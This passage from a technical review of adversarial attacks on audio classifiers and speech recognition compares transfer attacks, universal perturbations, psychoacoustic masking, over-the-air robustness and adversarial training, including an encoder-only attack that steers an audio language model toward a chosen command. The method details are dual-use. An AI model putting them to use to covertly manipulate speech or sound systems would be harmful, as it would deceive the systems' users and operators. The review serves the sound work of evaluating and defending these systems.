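The attack did need the network's output probabilities. Real services often reveal less, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They developed attacks for classifiers that limit queries, show only some of the scores or return only a label, and one of their targeted attacks worked against Google's commercial image service. According to *PhantomSound* (2023), a paper on attacking speech systems, existing methods for attackers who see only labels either train a substitute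 network or use many queries to find the boundary between labels.

An attacker can fool an audio classifier without using gradients. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) cites a black-box attack by Alzantot and colleagues on a classifier of spoken commands. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate perturbations, combines the most promising ones and makes random changes to the results. It made the classifier output the attacker's chosen command 87% of the time.

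The number of queries an attack needs also depends on how much noise the attacker may add. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) compares attacks allowed 5,000 queries each, but finds that about 100 are enough when the perturbation limit is 0.1. If samples run from −1 to 1, a perturbation that reaches this limit at every sample is as loud as a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, which makes the low query count much less impressive.

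### Five classifiers under the same attacks

In 2019, Subramanian and colleagues tested both white-box attacks and transfer on the same five open-source networks, which came from entrants to a 2018 sound recognition competition. The networks choose among 41 labels, including bass drum, telephone and tearing, and had correctly labelled between 81% and 90% of the test clips.

Three of the networks came from one team and took log-mel spectrograms as input: VGG13, a convolutional network; CRNN, which adds a recurrent layer; and GCNN, which uses gates to control what its convolutional layers pass on. The other two were versions of DenseNet, in which each block of layers also passes on its own input. One version took log-mel spectrograms and the other took the waveform.

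Subramanian and colleagues attacked 246 clips, six from each class. They ran untargeted attacks and counted a success when the network's label changed. These are the averages that they report across the five networks:

| Perturbation | Success rate | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 21.1% | 20.0 dB |
| FGSM | 31.1% | 20.0 dB |
| DeepFool | 99.99% | 41.8 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.5% | 46.2 dB |

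At the same loudness, FGSM changed only ten percentage points more of the labels than white noise did. DeepFool changed nearly all of the labels with about a twelfth of the amplitude. All three attacks had access to the same model weights, so access is not enough if the attacker computes the gradient only once.

The summary figures don't match the paper's results for each network. DeepFool failed once in 1,230 attempts, which gives a success rate of 99.92%, not 99.99%. The SNRs for the individual networks average about 50 dB for DeepFool and 51 dB for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The summary's 41.8 dB for DeepFool is the same as its figure for the waveform network, so someone may have copied it by mistake. If so, the perturbations were quieter than the table shows.

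The Carlini-Wagner attack failed six times, all on the two DenseNets. These models average the probabilities from eight output layers, so they have no single set of logits, and Subramanian and colleagues had to attack the probabilities instead. Carlini and Wagner had found on handwritten digits that attacking probabilities often fails, but here it failed on at most 2% of the clips.

The waveform DenseNet also needed the loudest perturbations, at 41.8 dB for DeepFool and 45.6 dB for Carlini-Wagner, compared with over 55 dB for the log-mel version. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks that take raw audio as input might be more robust. That is possible, but they tested only one such network.

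DeepFool most often changed the label to "tearing", and the Carlini-Wagner attack to "telephone". Subramanian and colleagues found no pairs of sounds that the networks regularly confused, and concluded that the new labels had no acoustic explanation. In a separate test, they tried to make the networks mistake each of six instruments for each of the other five, and succeeded much less often than in the untargeted attacks.

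### What happened on the other networks

Subramanian and colleagues then played each network's DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner clips to the other four. This table gives the percentage of clips on which the perturbation also fooled the second network:

| Network used to compute the perturbation | VGG13 | CRNN | GCNN | DenseNet, log-mel | DenseNet, waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 5.9 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
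| CRNN | 5.7 | – | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GCNN | 10.0 | 6.7 | – | 0.4 | 0 |
| DenseNet, log-mel | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | – | 0.2 |
| DenseNet, waveform | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | – |

The attack almost always worked when it used the target network's own weights, but at most 10% of the time when it used another network's, even though all five networks had learned the same task from the same data. Transfer was highest among the three networks that came from one team and shared a front end.

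Almost no attacks transferred from the spectrogram networks to the waveform network. The 0.2% in the last column is a single clip out of 492. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that similar architectures help transfer because this clip came from the other DenseNet, but one clip is far too little evidence for that.

Perturbations from the waveform DenseNet transferred to the first three networks two to three times as often as those from the log-mel DenseNet. This is unexpected if a shared front end matters most, but loudness could explain it, since the waveform DenseNet's perturbations were the loudest of all and the log-mel DenseNet's were the quietest.

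### Why small perturbations rarely transfer

A minimal perturbation moves the input just past one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is usually somewhere else. In the earlier two-sample example of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the margin was 5 − (3a + 4b), and the smallest successful perturbation was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second network has a margin of 5 − (4a + 3b). The same perturbation lowers this margin from 5 to 0.2, so the second network still gives the right label.

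A slightly longer perturbation would have fooled both networks. With κ = 5, the attack produces the perturbation (1.2, 1.6), which gives the second network a margin of −4.6. But if a third network has a margin of 5 − (4a − 3b), the 4a and 3b terms cancel, and a perturbation in this direction never fools it, however long it is.

More generally, let d be the distance from the clip to the second network's boundary, and θ the angle between the two networks' gradients. If both boundaries are straight, a perturbation along the first network's gradient must have a length of

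d / cos θ

to fool the second network. When the gradients match, cos θ is 1 and the perturbation can be as short as one computed on the second network itself. When cos θ is 0.1, it must be ten times as long, or 20 dB louder.

This explains why higher confidence helps, as Carlini and Wagner found when they raised κ on handwritten digits. It also means that the quietest perturbations should be the least likely to transfer. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a clear example, using inaudible perturbations against networks that remove noise from speech. These perturbations did not transfer between different networks, or even between three versions of one network, Demucs. Computing a perturbation on two versions at once had only minor success against the third. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which perceptible perturbations did transfer.

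An attacker can also look for a direction that different networks share. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) shape the perturbation to match basic acoustic features from a speech network instead of relying on the more specialised features in its upper layers. They report significantly better transfer across three speech recognition systems.

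### One perturbation for many clips

A universal perturbation, like the one Hussain and colleagues added to every video, works on most clips. The attacker needs the model's weights and some sample recordings to compute it, but can then add it to new clips without further calculation.

Abdoli and colleagues tried two ways of computing a single perturbation that works on many clips. Their greedy method goes through a set of clips one at a time. If the network still classifies a clip correctly, the method finds the smallest extra change that fools the network and adds it to the perturbation. Their penalty method works on batches of clips and minimises the level of the perturbation plus a penalty on the logits, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does for one clip.

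The experiments used 1,000 training clips of city sounds and 874 others for testing. All five networks took the waveform as input. In untargeted attacks, the penalty method changed between 83% and 92% of the labels, at average SNRs between 19 and 30 dB. In targeted attacks, which aimed at each of the ten classes in turn, it produced the chosen label 85% to 97% of the time.

The greedy method sometimes overfitted to its training clips. On one network, its perturbation fooled the classifier on 91% of the clips used to compute it but only 41% of the test clips. The penalty method achieved 90% and 88%, respectively. It could also compute perturbations from a single clip, and these changed 70% of labels on average at an SNR of 18.5 dB.

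These louder perturbations also transferred more often than those of Subramanian and colleagues. Untargeted perturbations from the penalty method changed between 10% and 70% of the labels on networks that the attack had not used. The results for the SincNet network fit the geometric explanation well. It was the easiest to fool directly, needing only a 30 dB perturbation, and perturbations made for the other networks fooled it 34% to 70% of the time. The perturbations made for SincNet were the quietest, and they fooled the other networks only 10% to 19% of the time.

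Ordinary noise may explain some of this. White noise at 20 dB changed 21% of labels in the study by Subramanian and colleagues, and Abdoli and colleagues don't report a test with random noise at the same SNRs. Noise is unlikely to explain a figure of 70%, but it could explain many of the lower ones.

Targeted transfer was much weaker. The penalty method's perturbations produced the chosen label on another network between 10% and 25% of the time. A perturbation that did nothing would average 10% over all ten targets, because each clip already has one of the ten labels. The greedy method sometimes did better, reaching at most 53%.

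### Transfer between pretrained models

Most of these transfer tests used networks that researchers had trained separately. Many developers now fine-tune a large public network, which means training it a little further on their own data. They may keep the final weights private, but an attacker can download the original network.

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection this gives in speech recognition. The researchers fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. They then ran an attack similar to PGD on the public originals and gave the altered clips to the fine-tuned models, without querying those models during the attack. The attack kept the SNR at 27 dB or higher, so the perturbation's RMS level was at most 4.5% of the clip's.

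Transcription errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words. The attack computed its perturbations for the public original models, and their average error rate under attack was 136%. The same perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average from 16.4% to 92.6%. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the damage somewhat but left the transcripts almost useless.

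This is less surprising given that Nafez and colleagues trained each model for four passes through the data at a low learning rate, so its weights, and probably its gradients, stayed close to the original's. But they report that the weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

Results are mixed when the models don't share a starting point. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two speech networks that read the waveform. Perturbations computed on one network raised the other's word error rate from 2% on unaltered speech to as much as 19%, and wav2vec 2.0 was about twice as useful as HuBERT for computing them. The perturbations were ineffective against Whisper. The paper mentions Whisper's log-mel front end as one reason, but Whisper also has a different kind of output stage and was trained on much more labelled data, so the comparison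 can't isolate the effect of the front end.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that attacks also transfer within the Whisper family, from the small model to the tiny and large ones. Its attack on acoustic features transferred better than the waveform attacks it was compared with.

Hussain and colleagues found little transfer between models that answer questions about videos. A perturbation computed for VideoLLaMA2 flipped 10.3% of that model's correct answers, but only 4.6% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen 3 Omni's. This attack barely worked even on VideoLLaMA2, so their stronger attack on that model's audio encoder is a better test of transfer. It reduced the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and altered sound to 0.50, where 1 means no change in direction. For the same altered sound, the similarity was 0.75 and 0.70 on the two Qwen encoders, and 0.62 on PANN,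 a widely used network for sound classification.

Transfer studies often average over every pair of networks, but a real attacker doesn't have to choose a source network at random. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, compared 60 detectors built on six architectures. An idealised attacker with several source networks and two attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time on average, even without a source that matched the target in both architecture and training data. They concluded that averaging over sources can make a detector look much safer than it is. Unlike the idealised attacker, a real one would have to guess or test which source works best.

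### How realistic is white-box access?

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a paper on fake images, calls white-box attacks "largely unrealistic" because deployed systems rarely reveal their weights. It also considers attacks that need many queries impractical in many real situations, which leaves attacks transferred from another model as the main threat.

The objection is reasonable for a bank or phone company that trained its own network and keeps it on its own servers, but weaker for the many audio systems built largely from public parts. In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector of synthetic sound with ten detectors of synthetic speech, six of which use the same public speech network, XLS-R. Their detector includes another public network, WavLM. They trained only the last two of its twelve transformer blocks, so the other ten are identical to the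 public version. Bhattacharya and colleagues similarly adapted PANN to city sounds and scenes by retraining only the upper layers.

An attacker may need access to only part of a model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about sound. The attack uses gradients from the audio encoder but not from the language model that writes the answer. It searches for one perturbation that makes the encoder's output for any recording resemble its output for a chosen spoken command. With the perturbation limited to ε = 0.02, average success rates on three tasks were between 73% and 93%. That limit allows noise only 14 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, so the perturbation may have been easy to hear. The attack also needs the encoder's exact weights, and would probably be less effective if the developer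 had fine-tuned them.

The results of Nafez and colleagues are the best evidence that fine-tuning a public model does not hide it from attackers. They are for transcription, where an attack can cause errors in many words of a single clip. A classifier gives one label, and its new final layer may have labels that the public model lacked. An attacker could still try to disrupt the encoder's output, but these results do not show that the effect on a fine-tuned sound classifier would be as severe.

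White-box tests are practical even when the weights are private, because the developer always has them. Such a test takes seconds or minutes per clip, and the result doesn't depend on how many queries an outsider might make or which substitute network they might choose. In a transfer test, a poor choice of substitute network can make a fragile classifier look safe. Private weights can also leak, and an offline sound-recognition app has to store them on the user's phone.

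A white-box success rate is a poor predictor of what an attacker without the model's weights can do. Subramanian and colleagues' attacks succeeded almost every time when they used the target classifier's weights, but at most one time in ten when they used another team member's network. A developer who builds on a public model can measure both risks by attacking the finished classifier directly, then testing it with perturbations computed on the public original.

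## Can people hear the change, and does it survive storage and playback?

An attacker usually wants a perturbation that people don't notice but that still reaches the classifier intact. These aims conflict because saving the clip or playing it through a loudspeaker can easily erase a very quiet perturbation.

### Why ε and SNR are poor measures of audibility

The same ε can allow noise that is faint in a loud clip but as loud as the clip itself in a quiet one. SNR corrects for the clip's overall level, but not for how the sound is spread within it.

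Suppose a one-second clip has a tone in its first half and silence in its second, with an overall RMS level of 0.1. A steady perturbation of ±0.001 has an SNR of 40 dB. In the first half, the perturbation is 43 dB quieter than the tone, but in the second half it is the only sound. If the attacker put all of the perturbation in the first half, at 1.4 times the amplitude, the SNR would still be 40 dB and the perturbation would be much harder to notice. In one glockenspiel recording that Subramanian and colleagues attacked, the Carlini-Wagner attack added noise to the silence at the end, while DeepFool added little there.

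SNR can also exaggerate how audible a change is. Reducing a clip's amplitude by 10% gives an SNR of 20 dB, because the difference from the original has a tenth of the original's amplitude. But the clip is only 0.9 dB quieter, which few people would notice.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, asked 18 people to judge attacks on a classifier of spoken commands and concluded that the usual measures of a perturbation do not reliably reflect what people hear. Speech researchers often compare the perturbation's loudest sample with the clip's loudest sample, and treat −32 dB or less as acceptable. The paper's demonstration page has examples as low as −35 dB and describes such perturbations as easily detectable.

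These were universal perturbations, each designed to work on any recording of one command, with an L2 norm of at most 0.1. Spread over 16,000 samples, a norm of 0.1 is an RMS level of about 0.0008, which is 42 dB below a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. Vadillo and Santana first tried a separate DeepFool perturbation for each clip, but found these so clearly inaudible that they switched to the louder universal ones.

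Other measures match human hearing more closely. Segmental SNR averages the SNRs of short stretches of the clip, so quiet passages count as much as loud ones. *Dompteur* (2021), a paper on speech recognition, uses it only as a rough approximation and adds listening tests. *FoolHD* (2020), which attacks speaker identification, uses a standard speech quality score called PESQ and a neural network trained on people's judgements of how similar two recordings sound.

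These scores can diverge sharply from SNR. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds deliberately audible noise to speech to hide private words. Average SNR was 1.8 dB on one dataset and −12.4 dB on another, but PESQ, which has a maximum of about 4.5, was similar on both, at 2.6 and 2.41. In *How to fool audio models for AI*, an article from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that finding a formula for what people hear is still an open problem, and that different kinds of sound will probably need different measures.

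### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. MP3 encoders use it to choose which details to discard, and attackers can use it to hide the noise they add. The two main studies of such attacks targeted speech recognition, so their success rates don't apply directly to classifiers.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimate the masking threshold in three steps:

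1. Divide the clip into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the level at each frequency, setting the loudest to 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that are the loudest within half a Bark, a unit of frequency based on human hearing.
3. Estimate how much each masker hides at nearby frequencies, and combine these estimates with the threshold of hearing in silence.

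The result is a threshold θₖ for each frequency k in each window. If pₖ is the perturbation's level there, the attack adds this penalty to its loss:

penalty = average over k of max(pₖ − θₖ, 0)

If the threshold is 50 dB, a perturbation at 45 dB contributes nothing to the sum, while one at 58 dB contributes 8. The attacker can therefore add fairly loud noise under a loud tone, but very little in silence.

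Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise the penalty from the start, so they first searched for a small perturbation under an L-infinity limit, much as in the Carlini-Wagner speech attack. They then removed the limit and pushed the perturbation below the masking threshold. Every 20 steps they increased the penalty's weight if the attack still worked, and every 50 steps they reduced it if the attack had failed. The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

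A year earlier, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, had used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. Instead of adding a penalty, they scaled the gradient at each time and frequency, so that the perturbation grew mainly where the threshold left room. A setting called λ allowed it to exceed the threshold by a chosen amount. These are their results on speech after 500 steps, where a low word error rate means that the system's output was close to the attacker's sentence:

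| λ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the hearing threshold | SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Stricter thresholds made the attack less reliable. In the last two rows, reducing λ from 20 to 0 dB lowered the SNR, which suggests more noise, but also lowered the excess over the hearing threshold. Listeners rated the λ = 0 clips slightly higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

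### What listeners notice

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on what the researchers ask them. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and gave each person one of three tests:

| Test | Unaltered clips | Carlini-Wagner speech attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the original as more natural when given both | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
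| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When people heard only one clip, they reported noise in the masked attack about as often as in unaltered speech, but they could often pick out the original when they heard the two side by side. The single-clip test is closer to a real attack, where the victim has no original for comparison, but only side-by-side tests can support a claim that the change is inaudible.

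Schönherr and colleagues found a similar difference. In a soundproofed room, 22 listeners transcribed the original and attacked speech with the same word error rate, 12.6%, and nobody understood the hidden sentence. In a separate test, listeners compared each original with its attacked versions and usually rated the original higher. They often rated the masked versions about as highly as the original in only one of the nine comparisons, which used a recording of birdsong.

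The same problem affects *SirenAttack* (2019), which includes one of the few listening tests of attacks on a classifier. Participants recognised 93.5% of unaltered spoken commands and 92.0% of attacked ones, and the paper concludes that the attack is stealthy. Although participants could still understand the words, about half noticed noise in the attacked clips, with 38.5% finding them a little noisy and another 10.5% finding them noisy.

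People can also detect more than their transcriptions suggest. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) tested a different kind of attack, in which speech is disguised as noise. People were right 62.2% of the time when asked only whether a clip contained speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Does rounding to 16 bits erase the perturbation?

One step of a 16-bit file is about 0.00003. If the original samples are already 16-bit values, saving the attacked clip in that format removes any change smaller than half a step. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, rounding would completely erase a steady perturbation more than about 76 dB below the clip. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.01, the threshold is about 56 dB below the clip.

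In their first 2019 study, Subramanian and colleagues report average SNRs of 93 to 109 dB for targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks between pairs of instruments. They did not test whether these perturbations survive rounding, but a calculation suggests that most would not. For a clip with a level of 0.1, a perturbation 109 dB lower has an RMS level of about 0.0000004, less than an eightieth of a 16-bit step. Even at 93 dB, it is about a fourteenth of a step.

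The high SNRs are probably a mistake, though. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, reused the attacked clips and lists an average of 50.5 dB for this attack, almost exactly half the first study's 102.7 dB. For L-BFGS, another targeted attack, from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, the two studies agree at about 56 dB. The higher figure may come from multiplying the logarithm of a power ratio by 20 instead of 10, which would double the decibels.

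At 50 dB, the perturbation's level is about 0.0003, or ten 16-bit steps, so most of these attacks should survive rounding. An attacker can check by rounding the clip and running the classifier again.

### MP3, resampling, noise and reverberation

The follow-up study tested how well the attacks survive more drastic changes. Subramanian and colleagues took clips attacked with DeepFool, L-BFGS and both versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, altered them in ten ways, and ran them through the same five networks again. The results are averages over all networks and attacks:

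| Change to the clip | Attacked clips that kept the attack's label | Attacked clips that returned to the correct label | Unattacked clips that kept the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbit/s | 91.6% | 8.3% | 100% |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 83.7% | 15.7% | 99.9% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 45.0% | 50.2% | 94.0% |
| Resampled to 20 kHz and back | 47.9% | 44.9% | 91.9% |
| Resampled to 16 kHz and back | 42.4% | 47.9% | 85.8% |
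| Resampled to 8 kHz and back | 27.9% | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| White noise at 60 dB SNR | 81.0% | 17.6% | 99.8% |
| White noise at 40 dB SNR | 31.7% | 63.7% | 97.9% |
| White noise at 20 dB SNR | 3.4% | 73.7% | 86.7% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 82.9% |

Most attacks survived ordinary MP3 compression, but few survived reverberation or loud noise. Some clips got a third label, neither the correct one nor the attacker's target, which is still a success if the attacker only wants a wrong answer. After reverberation, 33% of the attacked clips were still misclassified, compared with 17% of the unattacked clips.

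The perturbations had average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB, so white noise at an SNR of 40 dB has roughly three to six times their amplitude. Nearly a third of the attacks still worked with this noise added, presumably because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do in a linear classifier. DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, kept its wrong label on only 16% of clips, compared with 44% for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack at almost the same SNR. The networks also gave the Carlini-Wagner attack's wrong labels a higher average probability, 0.71 compared with 0.35 for DeepFool.

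How well resampling undid the attack also depended on the type of network. Resampling to 20 kHz, which removes everything above 10 kHz, returned about 97% of attacked clips to the correct label on the DenseNet that takes waveforms as input, but only 72% on the version that takes log-mel spectrograms. The perturbations for the waveform network therefore probably depended more on high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the mel scale makes the spectrogram network rely less on those frequencies.

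The type of sound also mattered. On one network, VGG13, neither noise at 20 dB nor reverberation restored the correct label to any attacked gunshot, although both worked well on average. None of the attacks took these changes into account, so an attacker who planned for them would probably do better.

MP3 compression is a particular problem for masked attacks because it discards details that people can't hear, which is where the perturbation is hidden. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their attacked speech, the system no longer output the target sentence correctly, but it didn't recover the original sentence either.

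### Playing the clip in a room

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker and also its reflections from walls and furniture. The impulse response r, which is what the microphone would record after a single click, describes how a room does this. If x′ is the attacked clip, the microphone receives

yₙ = Σₖ rₖ x′ₙ₋ₖ

Suppose a reflection travels 1.7 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 5 milliseconds later at half the amplitude. At 200 Hz, the delay is a full cycle, so the reflection adds to the direct sound and makes it 3.5 dB louder. At 100 Hz, the delay is half a cycle, so the reflection partly cancels the direct sound and makes it 6 dB quieter.

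When an adversarial clip is played aloud, the room changes the original audio and the perturbation in the same way, so early reflections leave the SNR at each frequency about the same. But the room also changes the features the classifier receives, and the attacker never computed a gradient for the changed features. Longer reverberation carries sound from one window into the next, so a perturbation calculated for one window mixes with the audio in later windows. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, and background noise can be louder than the perturbation.

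Attackers can plan for these effects by simulating many rooms. Qin and colleagues picked a random simulated room at each gradient step and computed the loss on the sound that would reach the microphone there. In simulated rooms they hadn't used in the attack, this method succeeded 63% of the time, while their ordinary masked attack and the Carlini-Wagner speech attack never succeeded. Listeners reported noise in all of the clips it produced, compared with 6% of unaltered clips. Adding masking reduced the share of clips with reported noise to 83%, but also lowered the success rate to about 50%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their attack did not fully work through real loudspeakers.

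*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) reports an attack that worked with real equipment. When computing the perturbation, Yakura and Sakuma restricted it to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, used 615 recorded impulse responses, and added random noise. With two music clips and three short target phrases, the attack worked in all ten playbacks of each clip, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. The SNRs were only 0.2 to 13.4 dB, so the quietest perturbation had about a fifth of the music's amplitude and the loudest was almost as loud as the music. No one in their listening test heard the hidden phrase, though listeners may still have heard the noise.

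*Imperio* (2019) also uses many impulse responses, and its attacks on a speech recognition system worked in different rooms, even without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) accounted for masking and room acoustics together from the start instead of adjusting a finished attack. This improved the SNR and listeners' judgements, but the transcriptions matched the attacker's intended text less closely.

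All four studies tried to produce chosen phrases. Getting any wrong label from a sound classifier should be easier, so a quieter perturbation might survive playback, but none of the studies tested this.

### Changing the tone instead of adding noise

Other attacks imitate the changes that a microphone or room makes to sound. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, multiply each mel band by a gain that stays the same throughout the clip, as an equaliser does. The attack can change only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the network, instead of every sample or spectrogram cell.

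They adapted PGD to find these gains. Every gain hᵢ starts at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. If gᵢⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to the cell in band i and window j, each step is

hᵢ ← clip(hᵢ + α sign(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)

The attack sums each band's slopes over the windows, and the sum determines whether it raises or lowers the whole band. If the gains multiply power, an ε of 0.1 allows each band to change by less than 0.5 dB, and an ε of 0.5 allows it to rise by up to 1.8 dB or fall by up to 3 dB.

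The printed formula leaves out part of the chain rule. Changing a gain affects a loud cell more than a quiet one, so the exact slope for the gain is Σⱼ Sᵢⱼgᵢⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ is the cell's original value. Suppose a band has two windows with values of 0.01 and 1, and slopes of 3 and −1. The printed formula gives 2, so the attack raises the band's gain. The exact slope is −0.97, which means the attack should lower the gain. If the code follows the printed formula, a corrected version might do more damage.

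Dettmer and colleagues attacked a spectrogram transformer, PaSST, and a convolutional network, CNN14, on datasets of environmental sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. They report that accuracy fell significantly on all three, even for small ε, but show the values only in graphs. The attack beat a random search for filters within the same limits in every case except CNN14 on instruments. Random filters are closer than the attack's filters to what would happen by chance with a new microphone.

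The attack was sometimes weaker than its limit allowed. At ε = 1, it could silence the clip by setting every gain to zero, but neither PGD nor random search reliably found this solution.

Dettmer and colleagues say that small filter changes are hard to notice and sound more natural than added noise, because they leave rhythm and timing intact. They provide audio examples but did not run a listening test, though they recommend one like Vadillo and Santana's. They also did not test playback, where the room's filtering would combine with the attacker's.

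Training PaSST on filtered clips made it much more accurate under the attack, even when the training used a very small ε. The benefit shrank when the attack's ε exceeded the training ε, and training with larger values made the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered clips. Environmental sounds remained the easiest to attack, possibly because that dataset had only 1,200 training clips. On the two larger datasets, the extra attacks made training take up to ten times as long.

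## Which defences hold up, and how should they be tested?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked clips with their correct labels. Dettmer and colleagues used a form of it when they trained a network on filtered clips. Other defences rebuild the audio before classification, aim to detect attacked clips, or use random noise to prove that small perturbations cannot change the label. A defence can look strong just because it was tested against a weak attack, so each result depends on how strong the attack was.

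### Training on attacked clips

Instead of making the loss small on the original clips, adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep it small after the attacker has done as much damage as ε allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which training approximates with an attack such as PGD:

1. Take a batch of training clips.
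2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each clip.
3. Hold the attacked clips fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

With K steps of PGD, each update of the weights takes K + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. Joshi and colleagues used ten steps in their 2021 study of speaker recognition, so training took about 11 times as much computation. Their network had to tell 40 speakers apart, and these are its accuracies on 1,283 test recordings:

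| Training | No attack | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 97.5% | 80.9% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 71.9% | 55.5% | 30.6% | 33.1% |

PGD training at an ε of 0.001 worked well against attacks at that limit and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points. Training at 0.01 lowered ordinary accuracy by 29 points, and accuracy under attack at that limit was still only 39.2%. With any larger ε, PGD training failed to converge. The last column is weak evidence of robustness, because the Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on loudness and probably ran out of steps on the recordings that were still classified correctly.

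Alfonso Sallo and colleagues had run a broader test on sound classifiers in 2020. They fine-tuned six image networks (GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet) on four kinds of spectrogram, using UrbanSound8K and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of environmental sound. They attacked each network with two versions of BIM, the saliency map attack, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and a black-box attack that estimates gradients. Then they trained the networks on FGSM examples and attacked them again:

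| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack, best network, UrbanSound8K | 91.4% | about 65% |
| Accuracy without attack, best network, ESC-50 | 71.8% | about 54% |
| Attack success, L2 norm of at most 3 | above 90% | 49% to 59% |
| Attack success, no limit | above 90% | above 90% |

The first two rows treat the published drops as percentage points. If they are relative, the networks kept about 68% and 59%. The drops ranged from 7 to 29 across all networks and spectrograms. The paper measures attack success by the area under a curve and does not report accuracy under attack.

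The most informative result is that, after adversarial training, the attacks needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large on average, or 3 to 9 dB louder. These attacks changed spectrograms. If the same increase applied to waveforms, an attack that had worked at an SNR of 45 dB would need an SNR of 36 to 42 dB, and the perturbation might still be hard to hear.

Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy. Heinrich and colleagues found that it raised bird classifiers' mean average precision on unattacked recordings by up to 10.5%, relative to the same networks trained ordinarily. Mean average precision reflects how well a network ranks the recordings that contain each species. The training clips came from people recording particular birds, while the test clips came from unattended microphones. Learning to ignore small changes may have helped the networks ignore differences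 between recording conditions. Joshi and colleagues' speaker network couldn't improve this way because it already labelled every test recording correctly.

Some methods focus on part of the spectrum. F-SAT trains fake-speech detectors on changes to high frequencies and, according to *SHIELD* (2025), improved their accuracy with and without attacks. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* also trains on high frequencies, between 4 and 8 kHz. Under PGD with an ε of 0.002, its detector had an equal error rate of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for the baseline.

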